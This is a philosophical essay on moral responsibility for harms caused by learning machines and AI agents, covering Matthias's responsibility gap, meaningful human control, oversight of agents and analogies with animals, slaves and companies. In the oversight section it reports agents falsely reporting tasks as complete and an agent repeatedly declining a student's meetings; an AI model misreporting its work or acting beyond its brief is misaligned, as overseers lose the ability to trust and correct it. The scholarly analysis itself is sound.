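Floridi and Sanders were willing to call a machine the source of a harm while leaving open who, if anyone, is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some harms seem to call for blame even though nobody can justly blame any person or machine for them. He called this a responsibility gap. The worry behind his argument goes back at least to a 1960 quarrel in the journal *Science* about a program that played checkers.

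### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The program scored each possible move using weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing to review its past games and work out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

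Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but he argued that they may understand it too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he did not know he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

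Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He kept this view, calling the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and complaining in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) about Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

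Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone can tell what it will do in time to stop it. Samuel wrote the procedure that adjusted the weights, so in his sense he had put everything in, but he could not have predicted which weights it would settle on. Blame normally requires knowledge as well as authorship, so even if Samuel was right about the machine's aims, it does not follow that its programmer is to blame for what it does.

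### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made a similar loss of control the basis of an argument about blame. It has four steps:

1. People can justly hold someone responsible only if she had control over her behaviour and its consequences. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the maker answers for one that does not.
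3. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules by which it acts. No manual can specify what it will do, so the operator never gains the control that the maker has given up.
4. Some of the harm such machines do is therefore outside any human's control, and it would be unjust to blame a human for it.

The manual in the second step can be common knowledge rather than a document. For example, everyone knows how to use a candle and what it normally does. If someone burns his house down while using one properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

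Matthias accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. In his example, a NASA technician steers a Mars rover by remote control, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the cost, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. Matthias fears that learning machines will make such cases so common that they threaten both the consistency of everyday morality and the foundation of legal liability. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war crimes committed by autonomous weapons.

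Matthias gives four main cases. In the first, the rover steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, uses these records to choose its route, and drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gained on Mars. In the second case, a group of lifts learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The third is a system that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, and it diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient. In the fourth, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves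 its battery, and it runs into a small child.

The cancer case does not fit the argument well, because it does not depend on learning in operation. The designers chose which kind of error to risk and knew what the choice would mean for patients. If they are not to blame, it is because their choice was reasonable, not because they lacked control. The dog is a better example, because nobody programmed it to gallop or could have warned the parents that it would.

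### From coder to creator

Matthias connects these cases to a change in what programmers do. A traditional programmer is a coder, who writes every instruction and can find and correct every mistake. The designer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, no longer decides the order in which the program applies the rules but can still read and correct them. A neural network contains no such rules, so its designer can only check its results on test cases. If the network keeps learning in use, those results go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program instead of the designer. Finally, a mobile agent may go wrong where its designer cannot see it. By this stage, the programmer has become what Matthias calls a "creator of software organisms", and much of the control has passed to the machine's surroundings and its users.

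He also thinks that errors are built into reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns from the rewards. Suppose a conference on the 34th floor changes the traffic in the tower for a week. The lift controller can learn how best to handle the new traffic only by departing from its usual pattern, and some attempts will make people wait longer. If it experimented with 2% of 5,000 calls a day, it would make 100 experiments daily. The designer could prevent these only by stopping the learning, and then the lifts could not adjust when the conference ended. Mathematicians may be able to prove that the average waiting time will eventually approach the best possible value, but that does not help the executive who is waiting now. The designer of a learning system has to permit errors that engineers would traditionally treat as faults to remove.

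Matthias argues in a footnote that the maker cannot settle who is responsible by publishing how often the system goes wrong. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, he says, a particular lift could still make an error.

The reasoning in this footnote matters because it would clear almost every manufacturer. A company that makes ordinary brakes can also predict only what proportion will fail, not which ones, yet people blame it if the proportion was too high or if it never bothered to find out. A company needs to know the failure rate when it decides whether to sell a product. Matthias is right that knowing the rate does not identify someone to blame for every failure. If the rate was acceptable and the company was careful, there may be no one to blame, but this is as true of brakes as of lifts that learn.

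### Blame for releasing an unpredictable machine

Matthias looks for control at the moment the machine acts, but many critics look at the earlier decision to use it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, compares the user of such a machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she chose to drive knowing that she might have one. Similarly, an army officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, even though he cannot control what the child does. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows, or should know, what kinds of mistake it can make, even though he does not know when or where it will make one.

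Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that people can be to blame for knowingly deploying a system that nobody can predict. The manager of a car company may be unable to explain why a vehicle behaves as it does, but she can fairly be blamed if she puts it on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behavior well enough. They are less sure about blaming the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

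Matthias concedes that a maker may be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but he adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. This reply depends on his claim that society needs learning machines because simpler ones cannot handle jobs such as planetary exploration and traffic control. The claim is much less convincing for a robot dog. People are easier to blame for choosing a machine when it would have been easier to do without it.

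Still, the epileptic driver seems blameworthy because her risk was unreasonable, so her case supports the critics only where the risk is unreasonable. If her doctors had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, she would still have taken a risk, but few people would blame her for the accident. The handbook chapter leaves out this difference when it says that those who take a risk accept responsibility for it. A company that releases an unpredictable machine for a good reason, after careful testing and with a low rate of harm, is more like the driver whose doctors cleared her. Matthias's conclusion may therefore hold for reasonable risks, although it is then less clear that the harm calls for blame at all.

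The chapter also accepts that there may be a gap where the consequences are unforeseeable. Whether a consequence is foreseeable depends on how it is described. Parents could not have foreseen that the dog would gallop to save its battery, but they could have foreseen that a moving robot might knock a toddler over. A broad description makes most harms foreseeable, but one as broad as "something may go wrong" makes people responsible for almost anything. The useful description is one from which someone could have worked out what precaution to take. For the dog, that precaution might be a speed limit, which would have prevented the injury whatever gait the dog learned.

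### Machines that stop learning before release

The third step of Matthias's argument is about learning in operation. He expected that useful machines would no longer have separate periods of training and use. Most language models still do, so the maker can report in a manual how the finished network did in tests. No set of tests covers every situation, but the maker can estimate how often the network will fail. Whether these models leave a responsibility gap therefore depends on whether Matthias was right to dismiss statistics.

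The argument only partly fits a language-model agent that keeps notes. The agent's behaviour changes in use, as the third step requires, and its maker cannot test every combination of notes and instructions. But the customer often writes the instructions and can usually read and delete the notes. She may have more control over the agent than the parents have over the robot dog, though only if the agent works slowly enough, or the stakes are low enough, for her to catch a mistake in time. Wiener's point about time scales applies to her even if the agent's weights never change.

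Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that keeps changing in use in ways nobody can follow in time, and that causes a kind of harm nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Such machines may exist, but they are a much smaller class than learning machines in general.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has been too narrow in another way, because people want more than someone to blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps. The table uses "accountability" in their sense, a duty to explain oneself, rather than in Floridi and Sanders's.

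| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to another person | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
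| Active responsibility | People who see and carry out their duty to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias's argument is about the culpability gap. The other three gaps can arise with software that never learns, if it is opaque or the people around it do not understand their duties. Even culpability gaps are older than learning machines, since large bureaucracies can cause harm without any individual doing enough to deserve the blame. An automated car involves still more participants, including the driver, the carmaker, the firms that supply its software, other drivers whose data the system learned from, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers.

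The handbook chapter separates a true responsibility gap from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is difficult to work out how much each contributed. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had given the captain no warning light. In Matthias's cases, by contrast, an investigator could know every fact and still find no one to blame.

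Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to worry about culpability gaps. People who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher described a further problem, which he called the retribution gap. People who suffer a serious wrong often want to see someone punished. A robot is not a suitable target and its makers may not deserve punishment, but victims may still want someone punished even if nobody was at fault, and they may blame a scapegoat.

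### Whether a gap is a problem

Several philosophers think these worries are exaggerated. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared learning machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable care. They argued that society accepts these collapses and can accept similar accidents with AI if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

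Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its makers, its users and its data. They also distrust a standard based on technical feasibility because it leaves the decision to experts. Courts used to rely on doctors to define good medical practice, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. This is a good objection to letting engineers set the standard, but it does not rule out an acceptable standard. Once there is one, the comparison with bridges is hard to reject.

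Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because holding someone responsible covers several practices. A victim who cannot fairly blame anyone may still be able to demand an explanation or insist on changes. Tigard thinks people can even hold the machine to account, by imposing sanctions and correcting its learned behaviour. His point about victims is persuasive, but he sets too low a standard for holding a machine to account. Retraining a robot dog may stop it from galloping, but it does not express the attitude that Wallace found missing from Schlick's theory, in which blame is only a way of changing conduct.

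In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why anyone should mind. The second challenge looks strong in Matthias's lift case, because the executive's company wants an apology and a better lift, and neither requires a wrongdoer. It looks weaker when a child has died. The handbook chapter argues that even in serious cases society can achieve the purposes of blame by other means. Engineers can repair the system to prevent another death, and a funeral can affirm the value of the person who died. But the purpose of blame is to express that someone wronged the dead, which a funeral does not do. A funeral therefore cannot replace blame if someone did wrong them, and if nobody did, there was nothing for blame to express.

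Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp drew that conclusion in 2023, arguing that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, so there is no responsibility gap. They worry instead about a control gap, where a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable because it lacks enough of the reasons-responsive control it should imitate. On this account, the main question about the robot dog is whether it was safe enough to share a flat with a child. That question is easier to investigate than blame, and people can ask it before anyone is hurt. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp agree with Matthias that, in the hardest cases, some harms leave nobody to blame, and deny only that blame would have been appropriate.

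### Meaningful human control

Engineers and managers can also try to prevent gaps through design. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a theory of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, building on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. The system in question includes the people and organisations around the machine as well as the machine itself, and it must meet two conditions:

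- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and also understands that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it.

A self-driving car may track the reason to brake for a pedestrian but not the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Tracing can fail because nobody has both the ability and the motivation to prevent a crash, as when a company's managers understand the car but do not care enough about safety, while its drivers care but lack the training to intervene.

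Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the theory to an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself when its sensing system failed, and the legal case focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened. They point out that the car's behaviour also depended on Uber's plan to test features on public roads before they were safe, and on the Arizona authorities' decision to allow such tests in order to attract technology companies. Uber and the authorities therefore seem to bear some of the blame, and both owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

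This account of the Uber case is convincing, but the case never involved much of a responsibility gap, since several people had knowingly accepted the danger. The theory is less helpful for the machines that trouble Matthias most. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a system that can reprogram itself may not demonstrably track anyone's reasons, and so may be incompatible with meaningful human control. Matthias had offered a choice between living with the gap and giving up the machines. Under this theory, anyone who insists on meaningful human control should give up these machines.

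### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers think that people can close a responsibility gap by taking responsibility themselves. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that a person can make herself answerable for what an AI system has done simply by declaring that she is, even after the harm has happened. Being answerable means that others may demand an explanation from her, not that she deserves blame. The declaration would work like consent, which changes what other people may do as soon as someone gives it. Trystan Goetze argued in the same year that designers are so closely bound up with the systems they build that they ought to take responsibility even when they are not at fault. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. A parent does something similar when she apologises and offers to pay for a neighbour's vase that her toddler broke.

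Goetze's proposal explains why the designer of the robot dog should not simply tell the parents that the accident was nobody's fault. Kiener's version has a weakness on its own, because a company can decline to make the declaration. Both proposals also shift the question from who is to blame to who will answer for the injury. If the designer volunteers, the parents have someone who will answer to them, but volunteering does not make her blameworthy.

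### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to show mathematically that some systems leave responsibility that nobody can bear. They consider groups of humans and AI agents that act together, which they call human-agent collectives. For each type of outcome there is one unit of responsibility to divide among the members, including the machines. They propose four axioms for a legitimate division:

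1. **Attributability.** A member receives a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability.** A member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the member did and what it knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

Problems arise when humans and machines influence one another in a loop. For example, a diagnostic system may inform a treatment system, which advises a doctor, who then corrects the diagnostic system. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each machine in the loop two scores between 0 and 1 and multiply them. The first score measures how often the machine acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest product in the loop and *c* the number of members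 in the smallest such loop.

Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first axiom nobody else can bear responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga then argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, no share can exceed this, so the shares add up to at most *c*(1 − *a*). The fourth axiom requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

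*c*(1 − *a*) < 1, or equivalently *a* > 1 − 1/*c*

For a loop of three, the threshold is 2/3. The third axiom plays no part in the contradiction.

Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate this with invented figures. In a hospital, the two machines in the loop have products of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The lower one allows a total of 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, well above the 1 needed. In a financial trading system, *a* is 0.621 and the total is 1.137, which is only just enough. If more independent trading agents raised *a* to 0.7, the total would fall to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. If officials review an AI system's drafts but the system does not respond to the officials within the same decision, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated collectives, and all behaved as predicted. They acknowledge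 that this shows the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real systems.

Many critics would reject the fourth axiom. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, write that "Responsibility is not a pie", meaning that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring a total of less than 1, but this only raises the threshold and still treats responsibility as a quantity to divide. They also appeal to joint and several liability, but that rule lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, which is closer to the critics' view than to their own. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility belongs to the group as a whole, as in some relational traditions such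 as Ubuntu ethics.

The second axiom is even more open to objection, because it conflicts with the fourth in cases that involve no AI. Suppose a driver reads her messages at the wheel, which creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and she kills a pedestrian. The second axiom limits her responsibility to 0.0001, and if nobody else contributed, the remaining 0.9999 cannot be assigned to anyone. Most people would say she is fully to blame, because the risk was high enough that she should have put the phone away. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases in their proof that a legitimate division exists below the threshold only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false of most rare accidents.

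The limit of 1 − *a* is doubtful as well. If the machines' moves are hard to predict, knowing more about the situation will not improve a forecast much, but the outcome may still be likely. A trader might have no idea what her programs will do next and still know that they will probably lose money by the end of the week.

Matthias may still see a gap in a division that satisfies all four axioms. If only one of the three members in the trading loop is human, she can bear at most 0.379 of the responsibility, and the rest must go to machines that nobody can sensibly blame. The theorem therefore does not prove that responsibility gaps exist. More usefully, it suggests that feedback between people and machines makes it harder to say who did what, and that designers can sometimes avoid this by having people review a machine's work without letting the machine adapt to them during a decision.

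### Oversight before the machine acts

Baum and colleagues start from the practical difficulty of supervising an AI agent. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. It drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests that seem unimportant. If she approved every action, she might as well do the work herself. If she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she might not notice that the agent had repeatedly declined meetings with the same student, who now has no supervision.

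They propose that she exercise much of her control in advance through a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must refer a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. For example, she may have left out that students come before committee meetings, and realize that she believes this only when she sees the agent do the opposite. The agenda is meant to achieve the tracking that meaningful human control requires by stating the broad commitments that a human assistant would pick up from colleagues.

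If the agent harms someone, the leader owes that person an answer, even if the leader was not at fault. Baum and colleagues take this idea, strict moral answerability, from Kiener's later work. The leader may be able to justify what happened, or to show that it was wrong but that she has an excuse. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she cannot be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to foresee. Kiener replies that she may have had no chance to respond to the danger when the agent acted, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. This reply accepts Matthias's premise that she lacked control at the crucial moment, but gives another basis for holding her responsible.

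Who else must answer depends on what went wrong. If the leader wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the results, she may be to blame in the ordinary way. If the agenda was sound but the agent did not follow it, the company that supplied the agent must answer. Both may have to answer for the same harm, and neither can refuse by blaming the other. If everyone did what they should and the student still lost her supervision, she is entitled to an explanation even though no one is to blame. Strict answerability therefore ensures that someone must explain the harm, but it does not close the gap in blame that Matthias identified. An explanation may be enough for the student, but it would not satisfy the desire for punishment that Danaher described.

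The proposal also demands a lot of the people and the technology. Baum and colleagues admit that an overseer can produce agendas and inspection records without controlling anything. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in AI agents, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. An overseer who relied on such reports would be checking false information. Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that cannot meet the conditions for proper oversight.

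The account covers only cases where one person oversees one or more agents. It leaves out agents that negotiate with one another, overseers who share the job, and institutions that act as overseers. A hospital that runs several systems from different suppliers under a committee's authority could fall outside the account for all three reasons.

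## How far comparisons with animals, children, slaves and companies hold

People answered for the conduct of others long before AI agents existed. Farmers answer for their bulls and parents for their toddlers, Roman masters answered for their slaves, and companies answer for their staff. Writers on machine ethics have drawn on all four cases. Each comparison explains something about learning machines but fails at a different point.

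### Working animals

In *The New Breed*, the MIT researcher Kate Darling (2022) argues that comparing robots with people leads us to assume that robots must replace workers and friends. She prefers to compare them with animals, which also sense, make their own decisions, act on the world and learn. Oxen pull ploughs, pigeons have carried messages, and the military has trained dolphins to find underwater mines. Although these animals were sometimes unpredictable, people used them for work that humans could not do alone.

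The comparison with animals makes the responsibility gap look less novel. Matthias worried about a robot dog that learns to gallop and knocks over a child, but real dogs also learn things their owners never taught them, and societies have had rules about this for thousands of years. An owner whose dog learns to open the gate must buy a better latch. Darling points out that some societies put animals on trial for their crimes. Hardly anyone wants to revive the practice, which suggests that people can accept that an agent caused harm without considering it guilty.

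Darling accepts that robots and animals differ. Animals feel, whereas in her view a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does. An owner may therefore wipe a robot's memory for convenience, but may not do anything comparable to a dog. An animal's species also limits what it can learn. In Darling's example, a dog can be trained to fetch a ball but not to vacuum a floor, although it copes better with surprises than a machine does. Anyone who buys a sheepdog knows roughly what it could learn to do, but a software agent's range depends on the tools its owner connects, and it may gain the power to spend money overnight.

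Animals also breed slowly, and a puppy does not inherit what its mother has learned, so a dog that learns to bite postmen does not produce a litter that already does the same. When a driving program learns a bad habit, however, an update can copy it to every car that runs the program. Rules that apply only after an animal has proved dangerous work tolerably well for dogs, but they would often take effect too late for software.

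### Children

Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares the designer of an AI system with a parent. Parents do much to shape their daughter, but nobody normally holds them responsible for what she does as an adult. List argues that a designer likewise isn't responsible for everything a machine does merely because he made it. This is a fair answer to Johnson's remark that a machine "learns as it was programmed to learn", which traces the machine's conduct to its designer but does not show that he is to blame.

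The parents' responsibility ends, however, because their daughter takes it over. If she breaks a window at six, they apologise and pay, but at thirty she is answerable for it herself. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities never become answerable, and their carers' duty to supervise them continues after they turn eighteen. If a machine never becomes answerable, its maker stays responsible for it as long as it runs, as the parents were when their daughter was six, and the comparison supports the opposite of what List wants.

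List would agree that growing up is the important part of the comparison with children. He thinks an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. Existing machines did not meet these conditions when he wrote, but he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not. It would be hard to know when one had, because software has no agreed equivalent of the age of majority, and a company facing a lawsuit would have good reason to claim that its product was fit to be held responsible.

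Makers also have powers that parents lack. They choose the machine's goals and training material, and they can restore an earlier version if they dislike the current one. But parents were once children and can often guess what a child is about to do, while engineers have no such experience to help them predict a neural network's behavior.

### Slaves

Roman law treated slaves as property, but many ran shops, lent money and managed estates. A master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which legally remained the master's. People who traded with the slave could then sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund. If the master had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of the business, he could owe the whole debt. If the slave stole or damaged something, the master could pay compensation or hand the slave over to the victim.

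The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version of the *peculium*. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* considers the idea as an alternative to legal personhood for robots, which seems premature. If a firm gave its purchasing agent a fund of €10,000 and the agent ordered goods worth €15,000, the seller could recover up to €10,000 under the *peculium* rule, but could not touch the firm's other assets. If the firm had told the agent to place that order, it would owe all €15,000. A seller who knew the size of the fund could decide how far to trust the agent, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was a person.

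Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, think the most useful lesson is that the Romans had several remedies at once and developed them gradually, as they balanced the interests of masters against those of traders. They do not regard Roman law as a blueprint, because slaves were people who could think and feel and could do far more than an AI system. This difference matters for the fund, because a slave had a strong reason to look after his *peculium*, which he might use to buy his freedom. A purchasing agent has no such reason, so the fund would protect the seller up to a point without making the agent careful.

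The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, uses the comparison with slaves to argue against giving robots any moral responsibility. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. Humans decide robots' goals, even if only by deciding how the robots will learn, so she thinks responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. An operator who misuses a robot is at fault, and so is a manufacturer who builds it badly.

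Bryson fears that people will waste affection on machines and that institutions will use them to avoid responsibility. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function, and well-educated colleagues still told her that it would be unethical to unplug it. She illustrates the second fear with an unstaffed railway station. When the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find passengers a taxi to the airport.

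Bryson's title has drawn more criticism than her account of responsibility. In a 2023 chapter, the philosopher David Gunkel attacks such proposals as "Slavery 2.0" (abstract on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023). He points out that Roman slaves already stood between the categories of person and thing. The word "slave" does not help Bryson, because it is wrong if robots are only tools, and if they are people, it is accurate and her proposal is indefensible. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks it is possible to create artificial people with full ethical standing, but he denies that giving them menial work would have to be slavery, since their makers could design them to want it. It is hard to say whether designing them this way would be kinder than slavery or a more complete form of it.

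Wiener had raised a different problem in 1960. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek philosopher, enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who must often have ended up directing his master. Wiener's claim is too strong, because a servant could be brilliant at finding means and still accept whatever ends his master chose. But no master can spell out everything he wants. The more he delegates, the more he relies on judgements he cannot check, and a servant who makes all the judgements has a good deal of power. So even if owners should answer for their machines, as Bryson argues, Wiener gives a reason to doubt that owning a machine is enough to control it.

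### Companies

List thinks companies are the closest parallel, because they are powerful agents that people have made and already live with. He defines an intentional agent as anything with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A company with sales forecasts, profit targets and staff fits the definition. List argues that companies really are agents, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and we usually accept, at least provisionally, that whatever our best explanations require is real. The argument does not apply to a crowd of pedestrians, since treating the crowd as an agent explains nothing.

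A group may even make a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose the three directors of a ferry company vote on three safety questions, and the ferry sails if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Is the hull sound? | Is the crew trained? | Is the weather safe? | Should the ferry sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
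| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ferry sails, although every director thinks it should stay in port. List cites general mathematical results of this kind to support the view that a group's agency does not reduce to that of its members. He concludes that it may not always be plausible to hold the members responsible for what the group does. In this example, though, the directors chose the rule and could see the result before the ferry left, so one could reasonably ask why none of them objected.

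The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows why List wants companies themselves to bear responsibility. An inquiry found that the company that ran the ferry was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the loss of life. List thinks treating the company as a responsible agent could have closed this gap. Well-organised companies can meet his three conditions, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments that judge what is permissible. People can also challenge a company's conduct on moral grounds and get reasons in reply.

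List describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it.

A reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that the parallel between companies and AI systems fails because people make up a company but only build an AI system. Some members of a company accept responsibility when they take their jobs. Nobody holds such a position in relation to a medical AI tool that keeps adapting after its sale, as the programmers lose contact with it and the hospital cannot catch every change. If nobody is fully responsible for what the tool does,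 the reply argues, it is unfair to make someone pay as if she were. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients instead. The reply adds that banning tools that are not moral agents could lead to deaths, since human doctors also make many wrong diagnoses.

List recognises the difference between making up an agent and causing one, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. An AI system may need no human participation once it is running, so he thinks it could be even more independent of people than a company is. That may be true of its agency, but his argument about responsibility still depends on the people inside the company. When an ethics committee answers a complaint, human beings read and understand it. List says that it does not matter how a group responds to reasons, provided that it does. Even so, companies are made up of moral agents, so their ability to respond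 to moral reasons does not show that something built out of circuits could do the same. Fines also work on companies through the people involved, since shareholders and managers dislike losing money.

The two cases are also starting to merge. The programme for a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of both humans and AI can be blameworthy. If two of the three ferry directors were programs, the company might still have a compliance department, but fewer of its decisions would involve anyone who could feel ashamed of them.

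### An agent that nobody can wrong

Animals, children and slaves can all suffer, and this limits what others may do to them. A machine that does harm but has no welfare would be a pure agent, which Floridi and Sanders thought only a supernatural being could be. Floridi also found it unclear what such a being could contribute to guiding human conduct.

The claim that a pure agent must be supernatural rests on equating being affected with being wronged. Anyone with a hammer can affect a delivery robot, but the robot may have no interests of its own for the hammer to damage, and lacking interests doesn't make it supernatural. List expects machines of this kind and describes them as moral agents without intrinsic moral significance. He thinks some companies already fit this description, since a company can do wrong but matters only because of the people and animals it affects.

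A pure agent would still be an odd member of a moral community. Much of everyday morality is reciprocal. People keep their promises partly because they want others to keep theirs. A machine without interests would have no stake in this arrangement. It would owe things to others but be owed nothing, and threats and gratitude would influence it only if its training had made it respond to them. List adds that philosophers have always written moral principles for humans to use, and that machines may need principles in a different form. For example, "Don't be cruel" is a usable instruction for someone who knows what it is like to be hurt, but it may not be for a machine that doesn't.

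### Whether machines could be moral patients

The most common view is that we can wrong an entity only if it can have experiences. List argues for a version of this view by ruling out two alternatives. If moral standing depended on the abilities that make something an agent, a company or a machine with human-level abilities would have human rights. If it depended on belonging to the human species, the rule would be arbitrary and would exclude chimpanzees. List therefore proposes that consciousness, or at least the potential for it, is necessary for mattering for one's own sake. Anything else can have only derivative rights, such as a university's right to own buildings, which exist because they are useful to those who do matter.

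List doubts that present machines are conscious. He relies mainly on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness requires the kind of dense internal feedback neuroscientists find in the mammalian brain. Conventional computers lack this feedback, but hardware modelled on the brain might have it. The theory is controversial, and some of its rivals link consciousness to how a system processes information, whatever the hardware, which makes consciousness in ordinary computers harder to rule out.

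Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that this uncertainty is a reason to act. They saw a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious, or would have a demanding form of agency that might also be enough for moral standing. They asked AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argued that anything with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserves at least some consideration. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, while saying it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status. This measure requires little sacrifice, but the argument is harder to accept when a precaution would require much more, such as never deleting a model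 that people need to replace.

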